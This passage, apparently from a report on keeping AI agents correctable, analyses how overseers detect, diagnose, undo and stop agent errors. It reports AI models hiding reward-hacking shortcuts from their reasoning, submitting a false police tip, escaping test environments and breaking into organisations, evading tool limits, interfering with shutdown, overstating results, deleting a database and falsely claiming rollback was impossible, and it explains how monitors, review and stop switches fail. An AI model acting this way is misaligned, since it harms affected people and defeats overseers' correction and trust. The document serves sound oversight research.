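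The definition of the recoverable set already contains a number that avoids this problem. For each error $e$ in the class $E$, we can ask how likely the overseers are to complete the whole repair within the time limit $T$, and then take the worst case:

$$q(x) = \min_{e \in E} P(\text{overseers repair } e \text{ within } T \mid x).$$

Each capacity then counts only as far as a particular error requires it. A state passes if $q(x) \ge p$ and the repairs lead to states that also pass. So the capacity to correct can be expressed as a single quantity, at least in theory.

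But a single quantity can't be calculated from separate scores for the four capacities. Suppose each one works 95% of the time, and correcting an error requires all four. If they always fail together, for instance because they depend on the same network, the correction succeeds 95% of the time. If they never fail together, it succeeds only 80% of the time. Delays also add up. If the limit is five days and a team needs two days to notice an error, two to diagnose it and two to restore the data, each step is within the limit, but the whole correction takes six days.

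The single number also doesn't show what to fix. If $q$ falls from 0.95 to 0.8, the cause could be shorter logs, an unreadable program or a lost password. And because $q$ is a worst case, it may not change when a capacity deteriorates if correcting the hardest error doesn't require that capacity.

Some researchers keep the conditions separate. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) requires an agent, among other things, to wait for approval, leave the off switch working and tell the truth. It proves that these conditions are independent of whether the agent does good. An agent can have a positive expected benefit while disabling the switch, telling people nothing and never waiting for approval. An agent that meets all the conditions can still do harm if its overseer approves everything, a case that Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition excludes. A score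 for benefit alone would therefore rate the first agent above the second.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes Nayebi's framework as lexicographic. Such a ranking compares options on the most important item first and uses the next only to break ties, so no amount of benefit can make up for a disabled off switch. This works well when one thing clearly matters more than another. It is harder to apply to the four capacities, because ranking shutdown first would mean accepting any loss of observation in exchange for a slightly more reliable off switch.

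With separate minimums, the company would not need a ranking. It could require that its logs cover 90 days, that a reviewer can explain a sample of the agent's changes, that staff can restore a backup within two hours, and that the off switch works in 99.9% of trials. A good result on one requirement could not compensate for a failure on another, and each failure would identify something the staff could repair. The company would still need an estimate of $q$, because all four requirements can hold while the full repair takes too long.

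## How can one tell whether overseers still observe and understand the system?

Overseers can lose the ability to observe or understand an agent while every file, backup and password stays in place. A company can check that its logs cover 90 days by opening the oldest one, but it has to test in other ways whether the logs still show what the agent is doing and whether anyone on the staff would recognise an error in them.

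### A model that stops mentioning its shortcuts

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Overseers read this text, called the chain of thought, because it can reveal that a model is about to cheat. This helps only as long as the model keeps writing down the relevant reasoning.

Google found a training run in which a model's written reasoning had begun to reveal less about its behavior. Google had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as editing a test so that a broken program passes it, to that reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26%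 more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

If we treat the 26% as a rise in the number of shortcuts, 100 shortcuts at the start of training become 126 at the end. Those not mentioned in the reasoning increase from 11 to 46, while those mentioned fall from 89 to 80. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating slightly less.

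Nothing outside the model had changed, and everyone who had access to the logs could still read them. Under a criterion based on the physical state of the world, the system would get the same rating before and after, even though its overseers could now see much less of what it was doing.

Google could measure this loss only because it could also detect shortcuts by looking at the solutions. If the reasoning is the only evidence of what a model is doing, nobody can tell how much the reasoning leaves out.

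Researchers can measure whether a model could leave things out of its written reasoning. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) uses two measures. The first is how well a model reasons without writing anything down, since a model that can do this has less need to reveal its plans. The second is how well it can control what it writes. Models that predict text better before further training also reason better without writing, as do models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes. Pachocki calls both measures imperfect, but takes them together as a sign that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

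The trend may already affect released models. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers said in September 2026 that OpenAI's Astra reasons less in visible text. The year before, OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a paper asking developers to report such changes. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its reasoning better than any current model, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark that measures this did not exist yet. Overseers can therefore become less able to observe a system before anyone can measure the change.

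### Seventy-two days to notice a false police tip

Overseers also have to observe the system early enough to act on what they see. On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, filled in a form about unsolved murders on a Philadelphia police website, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

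Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police, who had not known about the tip, called the delay unacceptable. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they then found it in the website's records, where it was marked as spam and had never reached an investigator. Removing the tip would have taken a minute at any point, but under a limit of five working days, like the one for the database agent, the overseers would have missed the deadline by more than two months. A company that kept its logs for only 60 days would no longer have had a record of the tip by 28 September.

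The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a token or a fee that restricted access to data, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Anthropic judges that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, but their dates show how long such errors can go unnoticed at a company that employs many people to look for them.

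Seventy-two days is not an estimate of the typical delay, though, because an average over known incidents leaves out those that nobody has found yet, which may well take the longest to find.

Some incidents come to light because of events elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and accessed the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that this disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records, where it found that Claude models had broken into three organisations. The review scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, but it missed a set of others in which Claude also had internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff came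 across these in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth break-in, from January.

The transcripts had existed all along, but the overseers misjudged which ones mattered because they didn't know that a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. An accurate record doesn't help much if people wrongly believe they don't need to read it.

### How much people would have to read

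Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. At five minutes per transcript, human review of the flagged transcripts would have taken about 770,000 hours, or more than 400 people working full time for a year. Reading all 481 million at that rate would have taken more than 20,000 people a year.

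People can read only a small part of the record, and how much they need to read depends on what they want to find out. Suppose the database agent makes 10,000 merges a month, of which one in 500 is wrong, and a reviewer needs two minutes to check each one and always recognises a mistake. To discover that the agent makes mistakes, she needs to see only one wrong merge, and checking about 1,500 at random gives her a 95% chance of that. This takes 50 hours. To repair the mistakes, she has to find as many of them as she can, and finding 95% of them means checking 9,500 merges. This takes more than 300 hours, about a month's work for two full-time reviewers.

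A filter can greatly reduce the review time. If software flags 200 merges a month, including nine in ten of the wrong ones, the reviewer needs less than seven hours to check them. But she now depends on the filter to observe the agent, and she won't notice if it starts to miss more wrong merges unless she also checks some of the merges it didn't flag. This matters most when the filter is another copy of the model, as in Anthropic's search, because the two copies may overlook the same things.

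Few published figures show how much human review AI agents need. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is unclear how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI. Without that number, a company can't tell whether 50 hours of review a month is enough.

### When the evidence is there and nobody uses it

A reviewer may read the relevant part of the record and still not understand it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A deviation was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed it.

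In one run in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Anyone who saw both the name change and the recipient could have worked out what was wrong.

These are failures by agents, so they don't show how often human overseers would have missed the same evidence. A language model did the annotation. The study covers only failed runs, so we don't know how often successful runs contain similar warnings. If most do, a reviewer who followed up every warning would spend nearly all her time on runs that would have succeeded anyway.

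In 88 of the runs, people had already labelled the step that decided the failure. In 37 of these, Wang and colleagues traced the fault to an earlier step. Both can be right, because the people were looking for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, while Wang and colleagues were looking for the first deviation. But a company that corrects only the later step may leave the original fault in place.

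A text search of a larger set of runs found a clearer misdiagnosis. In 26 of 58 runs by one system, a content filter shut down the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In most of those 26 runs, the human labelers blamed a different agent.

When reviewers cannot read a whole run, they tend to read the agent's own summary. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in October 2026 that models attempting AI research overstated their results in their write-ups. A manager who relied on such a write-up might approve a method that barely worked, and the text would give her no reason to check the data.

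### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues consider a company that uses AI to do its AI research. They define oversight as the extent to which an actor understands the process and exercises informed control over it, and the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight the process needs and the oversight it gets. The gap can therefore grow even if the company does more checking every year. If people check 100 hours' worth of work when 120 hours' worth needs checking, the gap is 20 hours. If they later check 200 hours' worth, but the work that needs checking has grown to 500 hours' worth, the gap is 300 hours.

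They also distinguish the oversight a company achieves from its "oversight capacity", the expertise, labour and tools it has, because a company may neglect oversight or decide it costs too much. The capacity to correct, as defined here, is closer to the oversight achieved, since it depends on what the people in place would do.

Automation could narrow or widen the gap. AI systems leave far more detailed records than human researchers do, nobody objects to monitoring them continuously, and researchers who no longer write routine code have more time to check it. But researchers may use that time to make AI more capable. They may also lose the detailed knowledge of the code needed to spot errors, while the AI produces more experiments and decisions for them to check.

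The paper proposes 14 metrics, several of which concern oversight. A company can record how much time its researchers spend on checking, how AI contributes to major decisions, and which actions AI may take without approval. These measures are the easiest to start with, but they are weak evidence that the checking works, since a reviewer can spend 20 hours a week approving things she doesn't understand. A company can also count attempts by AI to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour, though a rise in that count could mean either that the AI is making more attempts or that staff are catching more of them.

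The most informative of these metrics, and the most laborious, is a retrospective. The company goes back over AI-generated work, such as deployed code, and calculates what share had defects at each level of human review. This tracks the gap directly, but only for defects that somebody eventually found. Comparing the levels can also mislead if reviewers spend most of their time on the riskiest code, because closely reviewed code may then have more defects than code nobody looked at. Assigning some reviews at random would solve this.

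### Skills that people stop using

Overseers may also become worse at the work they are supposed to check. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The doctors were experienced, and the second period began only a few months after the first.

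The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop, and the 95% confidence interval for its size runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The drop is still worrying for a plan that relies on people to take over if the AI fails, because the doctors may now be less able to work alone than they were before the AI arrived.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest difference on questions about finding errors in code. This is stronger evidence of causation than the colonoscopy study, but it concerns failing to acquire a skill rather than losing one. The result for oversight may be much the same. A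 company that hires new administrators to supervise its database agent could find after five years that none of them has ever merged records by hand.

### Planting faults

The most direct way to test whether reviewers would notice errors is to plant some. Someone who is not on review duty alters the agent's output, for example by adding a wrong merge or addressing an email to the wrong customer. The reviewers know that such tests happen, but not when. The tester keeps a private list of the planted errors, stops them from reaching any customer, and removes any the reviewers have not found by the deadline.

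The company should record how many faults the reviewers found in time and how long each one took to find. The average delay alone would be misleading because it leaves out the faults they never found. If reviewers find 60 of 100 faults on the first day and 10 on the third, but miss the other 30, the average delay is still only 1.3 days.

The same exercise can test understanding. After reviewers find a fault, they write down its cause and predict what their remedy will do. The tester then checks the prediction by applying the remedy to a copy of the database. Suppose reviewers find 90 of 100 faults, identify the cause of 70 of those, and correctly predict the effect of the remedy for 60. They can observe 90% of such errors, but they understand only 60% well enough to repair them with confidence.

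Chan and colleagues propose a harsher version, in which an AI system is instructed to sabotage experiments, insert hidden weaknesses in code or manipulate results, and the company records what percentage of the attempts its oversight catches. The exercise has to run in a sealed copy of the company's research environment, which is expensive to build and may not be fully realistic. The exercise also doesn't measure how likely an AI is to attempt sabotage without instructions.

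Suppose reviewers find all of 300 planted faults. If their true miss rate is $m$ and the trials are independent, the chance of this is $(1-m)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $m$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-m)^{300} = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; m = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

So the company can be 95% confident that its reviewers miss no more than about 1% of such faults. For any large number of trials $n$ without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about $3/n$. If the reviewers had missed three of the 300, the bound would be about 2.6%.

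Strict requirements quickly become impractical to verify. To show that they notice at least 95% of errors, reviewers must catch 59 planted faults without a miss. A company that expects a hundred errors and wants a 99% chance of repairing them all needs a success rate of about 99.99% per error, as calculated earlier. Demonstrating that rate just for noticing errors would require planting about 30,000 faults.

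The trials also have to be independent, and planted faults often aren't. If the 300 faults are 30 copies each of ten kinds, and reviewers who recognise one copy of a kind recognise all the others, then the company has run only ten independent trials and the upper bound is 26%.

### Faults that nobody planted

The bound applies only to faults like those in the test. If nine in ten real faults resemble the planted ones, and reviewers miss 1% of those and 60% of the rest, they miss almost 7% overall. The company can't measure the 60% by planting faults, because people plant the faults they can think of, which are also the ones reviewers know to look for.

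One partial remedy is to have two reviewers independently check the same work for real errors. If the first finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, including 20 that the first also found, the second has caught half of the first reviewer's errors. If the second also caught half of all the errors, there are about 60 in total. Together the reviewers found 50, which leaves about 10 that neither found. This estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to find, as is probably the case when reviewers have the same training.

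An agent that tries to avoid detection causes a bigger problem. Suppose reviewers always catch 299 of 300 kinds of fault and always miss the last. Their average miss rate is a third of 1%, but an agent that knows which kind they miss will use only that kind. Random testing measures how well reviewers catch accidental faults, so a good score is weak evidence that they would catch sabotage. Testers who deliberately search for what reviewers miss provide better evidence, but only if they search about as well as the agent.

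Chan and colleagues note that advanced models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. This could spoil a test in which an AI is the saboteur, since it might attempt only crude sabotage once it realises that the test is an exercise. It could also spoil a test in which an AI is the reviewer, since it might report every fault that looks planted and let real ones pass. Planted faults copied from past incidents would be harder to recognise, at least for a while. The problem doesn't affect a test in which one person alters the agent's output and another person checks it.

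### The same reviewers and a faster agent

A test result applies to a particular group of people checking a particular agent at a particular pace. Suppose five administrators each have 30 hours a week for review and need 15 minutes per change, so together they can check 600 changes a week. They catch 80% of the faults in what they check. If the agent makes 500 changes a week, they can check them all and catch 80% of its faults. If a new version makes 5,000 changes a week, they can check 12% of them and will catch fewer than 10% of its faults. If the changes also become so complicated that each takes 45 minutes to check and the administrators catch only half the faults in what they check, the figure drops to 2%, even though they are as skilled and diligent as before.

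Delay can rise even more suddenly. In the simplest model of a queue, which treats the team as a single reviewer and lets changes arrive at random, the average time until someone has checked a change is

$$\frac{1}{600-\lambda}$$

weeks, where $\lambda$ is the number of changes per week. At 500 changes this is 18 minutes of working time. At 590 it is three hours, and at 599 a whole week. Above 600 the backlog grows for as long as the agent keeps working. A team that looks comfortable in a test at 500 changes may therefore fall far behind after an increase of 20%.

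Better tools can raise the limit. Chan and colleagues compare AI-assisted oversight with high-level programming languages, which let people write far more complex software than they could in machine code and still have it do roughly what they intended. If a tool cuts the time per change from 15 minutes to three, the five administrators can check 3,000 changes a week. They would have to repeat the planted-fault test with the tool, since a faster check may catch fewer faults. If they might have to work without the tool, they would also have to repeat the test without it.

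The company could also limit the agent to 500 changes a week. The reviewers' test result would then stay valid for as long as they could understand the changes. But the company would give up nine-tenths of the new version's speed, and a competitor that did not review its agent's work would not have to slow its agent down.

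## How can one tell whether overseers can still undo and stop what it does?

Recognising an error helps only if the overseers can reverse it and keep the agent from repeating it. Most companies have a restore command and a stop button, but both can work as designed and still leave the damage in place. A company therefore has to test whether these controls reverse the error and prevent it from happening again, as well as whether they respond.

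### Five classes of action

Some actions are easy to undo and others are impossible to undo, whatever tools the staff have. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five reversibility classes for AI agents' actions and applies them to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software. The table gives an example of each class for the database agent.

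| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a customer record | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Editing a private file after copying it | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, to an accepted equivalent | Ordering printed letters that the company can cancel for a fixed fee | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
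| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a colleague's access | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Impossible | Emailing a customer's address to a stranger | Never act alone |

Exact restoration is possible only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it already has the power to write it back without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. An activity log may meet only the first of these requirements.

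Compensating for an action is weaker than undoing it. Suppose the agent charges a customer €80 twice and the company refunds the second charge three days later. Her balance is right again, but she may have missed another payment in the meantime. The refund counts as compensation only if she accepts the remaining difference and the company knows roughly how large it could be.

Once a secret is disclosed, staff can neither undo the disclosure nor compensate for it. They can delete the message, but the recipient still knows what it said. Waghmare and Sufi put every intended disclosure to outsiders in R4, and a company that adapts the scheme may not move one to a lower class. This is a sensible default, though the harm from some disclosures is easier to limit. If the agent leaks a password, staff can make it useless within minutes by changing it, but a woman whose address has reached her former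 husband would have to move house.

The scheme has to change slightly before it can measure the capacity to correct. It is meant for deciding when an agent may act alone, so an action can be rated restorable because the agent could reverse it, even if the overseers could not. For example, the encrypted backup in the first section may be R1 for the agent and R4 for the staff. Removing a colleague's access is R3 for an agent that cannot restore it, but trivial to reverse for a manager who can. A company should therefore classify each action by the ability of the people on duty to reverse it.

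The labels are still uncertain. In the draft classification, 203 of the 536 tools have some effect, and 115 of those are irreversible. Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 tools with suggestions from an AI and agreed with the draft on 75. He chose a higher class for 67 and a lower one for six. Part of the disagreement concerned how far to follow an action's effects, for example whether to count a notification that goes out automatically when a file changes. The draft may well be too optimistic, but one reviewer who saw an AI's suggestions isn't enough to settle that.

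### When the undo works and the work is lost

Waghmare and Sufi also tested several undo procedures. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a colleague then made a legitimate change to it. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy erased the colleague's change in all eight trials. A procedure that compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit preserved the colleague's change when it was in a separate paragraph. When both had edited the same line, this procedure left the file unchanged so that someone could resolve the conflict.

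Whether an action can be undone can also depend on details that aren't clear from a tool's name. In small tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored text from a more elaborate editor. A company therefore can't assume that an action can be undone just because an undo command exists. The test cases were chosen to probe particular claims, so they don't measure how often undo fails in practice.

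Restoring an earlier state usually does more harm the longer it is delayed. Suppose the company's staff make 400 legitimate changes to the database each working day. If they discover the agent's mistake after an hour of an eight-hour day, going back to the last good snapshot loses about 50 of those changes. After ten working days, it loses 4,000. The snapshot is still intact, but restoring it at that point does more damage than most mistakes.

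In a useful drill, staff plant an error in a copy of the system, let normal work continue for a few days, and then try to remove the error using only their own passwords and tools. They pass if the error is gone and the later work is still there. Repeating the drill with longer delays shows roughly when restoring stops being worthwhile.

### What a checkpoint leaves outside

Many agent systems save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's plan, memory and working files that let it resume after a failure. A checkpoint doesn't cover anything the agent has already sent to the outside world.

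Suppose the database agent saves a checkpoint at 10:00, refunds a customer €4,000 at 10:05 and crashes at 10:06. When the staff restore the checkpoint, the agent has no record of the refund, so it pays again. Wang and colleagues note that agents restored by current frameworks can repeat committed actions, including payments, in this way.

Ordinary software avoids this by attaching a key to each request, so that the recipient can recognise and ignore duplicates. This works less well for language-model agents because the model rewrites the request each time. The first version might read "refund for order 1182" and the second "€4,000 back to Meyer". If the key comes from the text of the request, the two keys differ and both payments go through. The company can avoid this by taking the key from the order number and keeping a list of completed payments somewhere the checkpoint does not overwrite.

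A restored agent may also repeat the original mistake. Wang and colleagues judged that resetting the agent to just before its error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs they studied. In 56, the error came from a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

The newest checkpoint isn't always the right one to restore either. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, describe an agent that saves an approved version of a document and later saves an experimental edit that fails a required check. If a tool then breaks down, restoring the latest checkpoint brings back the rejected edit. The agent might still repair it and deliver a good document, and then neither the final result nor a comparison of the restored files would reveal the bad choice. Sometimes the agent shouldn't resume. If nobody knows whether the €4,000 left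 the account, somebody should ask the bank before the agent tries again.

### Believing that nothing can be undone

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database and then told him a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked.

The saved data existed throughout, but someone who believed the agent's statement might have given up on restoring it, and the recoverable set has to reflect that. Suppose restoring a database succeeds 98% of the time when someone tries, but 30% of administrators would believe the agent and not try. The chance of recovery is then about 69%. An honest mistake by the agent has the same effect as deception.

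To find out whether damage can be undone, staff should check the backup system or practise restoring from it, and never rely only on the agent that caused the damage. This also protects them from trusting a backup that nobody has ever tried to restore.

### Thirty-five seconds

Interruptibility requires that operators can stop an agent, reverse its actions, and pause or redirect it whenever they choose. The agent must have no way to tamper with the controls. This last requirement matters in practice because some models have interfered with shutdown in tests.

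OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping jobs across the company's research computers. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training and sends the job's ID to Control Room if it finds a serious problem. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The delay comes from a cache in the permission check, and OpenAI is trying to shorten that delay.

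If the Control Room switch breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the switch works again. Railway air brakes likewise engage when the air pressure fails. This design makes the switch hard to disable, but any fault in it halts every connected job.

In the 35 seconds after the order to stop, a hundred agents that each act once every five seconds could perform up to 700 more actions, while a single agent that acts every ten seconds would perform three or four. An extra 700 file reads would hardly matter, but 700 emails or payments would be a serious incident.

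The figure also covers only the model's output. If the agent has already started a script that deletes 1,000 files a second, the script could delete another 35,000 files before the output stops and then keep going, because it no longer needs the model. A company that tests its own switch should measure the time from the stop order to the last effect on the outside world, which may be much longer than the time until a message confirms the stop.

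Stopping a system also depends on someone giving the order. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) mentions an alert that did not lead to the expected stop among OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures. A drill that begins when somebody presses the stop button would miss this kind of failure, so some drills should begin with the alert.

### The time budget

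Stopping is only one of four delays. If we measure from the moment an error occurs, the overseers succeed only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{stop}} + t_{\text{repair}} < t_{\text{irreparable}},$$

where the last term is the time until nobody can repair the error. The company can choose its own limit $T$ in the definition of the recoverable set, but it gains nothing from choosing one longer than this.

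In one possible failure, the agent starts deleting customer records, and the only other copy is a replica that receives all changes from the live database every ten minutes. In another, the agent sends a few refunds a week to the wrong accounts, and the bank can recall a payment only within 30 days.

| | Deleted records | Wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20 seconds | 24 days |
| Diagnosis | 30 minutes | 2 days |
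| Stopping | 35 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Repair | 5 minutes | 5 days |
| Total | about 36 minutes | 31 days |
| Time available | 10 minutes | 30 days |

The overseers fail in both cases, and a faster switch would not help in either. In the fast failure, diagnosis takes more than four-fifths of the total time, so the remedy is to stop the agent first and diagnose the problem later. If the alert automatically halts the agent and freezes the replica, the emergency is over after 55 seconds, and the staff can do the rest without time pressure. In the slow failure, detection takes more than three-quarters of the total time. A weekly check of refunds would cut detection to at most seven days and the total to at most 14. If detection had taken as long as it did with the false police tip, even instant diagnosis and repair would have come too late.

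The 30 minutes for diagnosis are realistic. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* reconstructs a typical AI developer's safeguards from public documents and puts the delay before human review at around 30 minutes, counted from when the agent finishes its interaction. If an agent makes a mistake five minutes into a three-hour task, a reviewer might therefore first see it almost three and a half hours later.

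The analysis requires that overseers can detect any safety-relevant action and intervene before the AI completes it. If they can't, the system must slow the AI down or hold back its outputs until they catch up. Holding back outputs often causes little disruption and also makes actions easier to undo. An email held in an outbox for an hour can be cancelled until it is sent, but not afterwards. Delaying each customer email by an hour would barely affect a three-day migration, whereas the same delay would make an agent that answers emergency calls useless.

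Organisations also add delays. In one of the paper's scenarios, a controller correctly sees the need to act but has to wait for a decision procedure until acting is useless. The public documents also name someone who can authorise early internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who can pause or restrict that use. Developers may well have assigned this role without publishing it. A company can check its own arrangements by asking night-shift staff who may stop the agent and seeing whether they all give the same name.

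### Copies, subagents and leftover jobs

On a large task, the database agent may start subagents to handle parts of the work and schedule jobs to run overnight. Ending the main process doesn't necessarily end these. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists several related ways a correct stop order can fail. Child processes may continue after their parent has ended, a cached password may still work after staff have withdrawn it, or the process may have moved to a machine the overseers don't know about. Automated systems may also have picked up a harmful output before the order arrived.

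Finding and stopping processes one by one is unreliable when there are many. If each of 50 subagents stops with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, all of them stop only about 61% of the time. If a surviving subagent can start new ones, the overseers may have to begin again. Cutting off something all the subagents need, such as model output, passwords or network access, is safer. OpenAI's system cuts off model output by refusing requests by job ID, but this reaches a subagent only if it runs under the same ID or the system has linked it to that job. When an ordinary shutdown fails, the analysis recommends ending processes at the infrastructure level, isolating the network or revoking credentials.

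None of this helps if the other agent belongs to somebody else. Suppose the database agent has passed 8,000 addresses to a mailing company, whose agent is now writing to the customers. The staff can stop their own agent in 35 seconds, but they have to telephone the mailing company to stop the letters. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of system: those in which one organisation governs every agent, those in which several organisations have agreed on common rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organisation can stop everything by itself only in the first kind. In the second, it can negotiate, before work begins, a right to stop its partners' agents. In an open environment there may be nobody to call, so the company has to assume it can't stop what happens with anything its agent hands over there.

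To check whether anything keeps running after an agent is stopped, the company can stop it and then look from outside for signs of activity, such as network traffic, password use and bills for model output. It should keep looking for longer than the longest interval between scheduled jobs, because an hour of monitoring could miss a job that runs only on Sundays.

### A switch that nobody can afford to use

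A switch that stops every process within seconds can still be useless if an essential service depends on the AI. The condition of caution described earlier rules this out in theory, since it requires that stopping remain acceptable. Overseers can test whether it is met by asking how long the service could continue without the AI.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to plan which drugs go to which ward. If the system is switched off, staff can do this by hand for six hours before doses start to arrive late. That is enough time for a fault that takes five hours to diagnose and repair. But if diagnosis takes two hours and repair takes ten, doses will start to arrive late halfway through. Stopping the system ends its errors but sets a second deadline, which diagnosis and repair must also meet.

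*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* requires that a deployment never create dependencies that prevent safe rollback or emergency shutdown. If it has, the AI may take no more safety-relevant actions until the overseers restore their ability to shut it down. The first rule is sound, but the hospital could not follow the second. Planning drug deliveries is a safety-relevant action, and the hospital can't suspend it for long because it relies on the AI to do the planning. A more workable rule would let the AI continue its existing tasks but take on no new ones, and would set a date by which enough staff must be able to take over.

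Dependence of this kind usually grows without anyone noticing. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, contrast a quick, open loss of control with one in which weaknesses accumulate until some event triggers it. The hospital may once have been able to manage for two days, but this fell to six hours as experienced planners retired and patient numbers grew, even though the switch worked in every test.

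Regular drills would reveal the decline. The hospital could run one ward by hand for an afternoon, then several wards for a day, and record when the first dose arrives late. If it considers even the afternoon on one ward too dangerous, it already knows it can't rely on the switch. If managers bring in extra staff for announced drills, the hospital will look better prepared than it is, so some drills should use only the people normally on duty. The drills also help staff keep the skills they would need in a real shutdown.

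## Can a runtime monitor enforce the boundary?

Drills show what overseers could do on the day of the drill. To keep an agent inside the recoverable set, a monitor would have to check before every action whether overseers could still correct the agent. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes a monitor for language-model agents that might be adapted for this. The method places a filter, called a shield, between the agent and its tools, and the shield permits only listed actions in each state. It then uses ordinary logs to compute an upper limit on the chance that any agent behind the shield does irreversible harm.

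### How the shield works

An agent's transcript contains everything it has read and written, and it keeps growing, so nobody could list the permitted actions for every possible transcript. Baheri and Wei reduce the transcript to a few yes-or-no facts, called predicates. Their simulated file system has four: whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it can write, whether it has confirmation, and whether it has issued a destructive call. These give 16 possible states. The agent can read, change permissions, write, delete, send or halt, so the shield is a table with 16 × 6 = 96 entries, each either permitted or forbidden. The shield always permits halting, which hands control to a human and ends the task.

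The next step is to estimate from the logs what each action does in each state. Suppose the logs contain 4,000 deletions from one state, of which 12% misfired. The true rate is probably close to 12%, but it could be higher. Baheri and Wei therefore surround each estimate with a confidence set. For an action with $k$ possible outcomes and $n$ recorded results, the set contains every probability distribution whose total difference from the observed one is at most

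$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{(2^k-2)R}{\delta}},$$

where $R$ is the number of state-action pairs with uncertain outcomes, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that any of the sets misses the truth. With two outcomes, $R=100$ and $\delta=0.05$, 4,000 results give $\beta\approx 0.064$. Any increase in one outcome's probability is a decrease in the other's, so the misfire rate can rise by half of $\beta$, to 15.2%. With only 400 results it could be as high as 22.2%.

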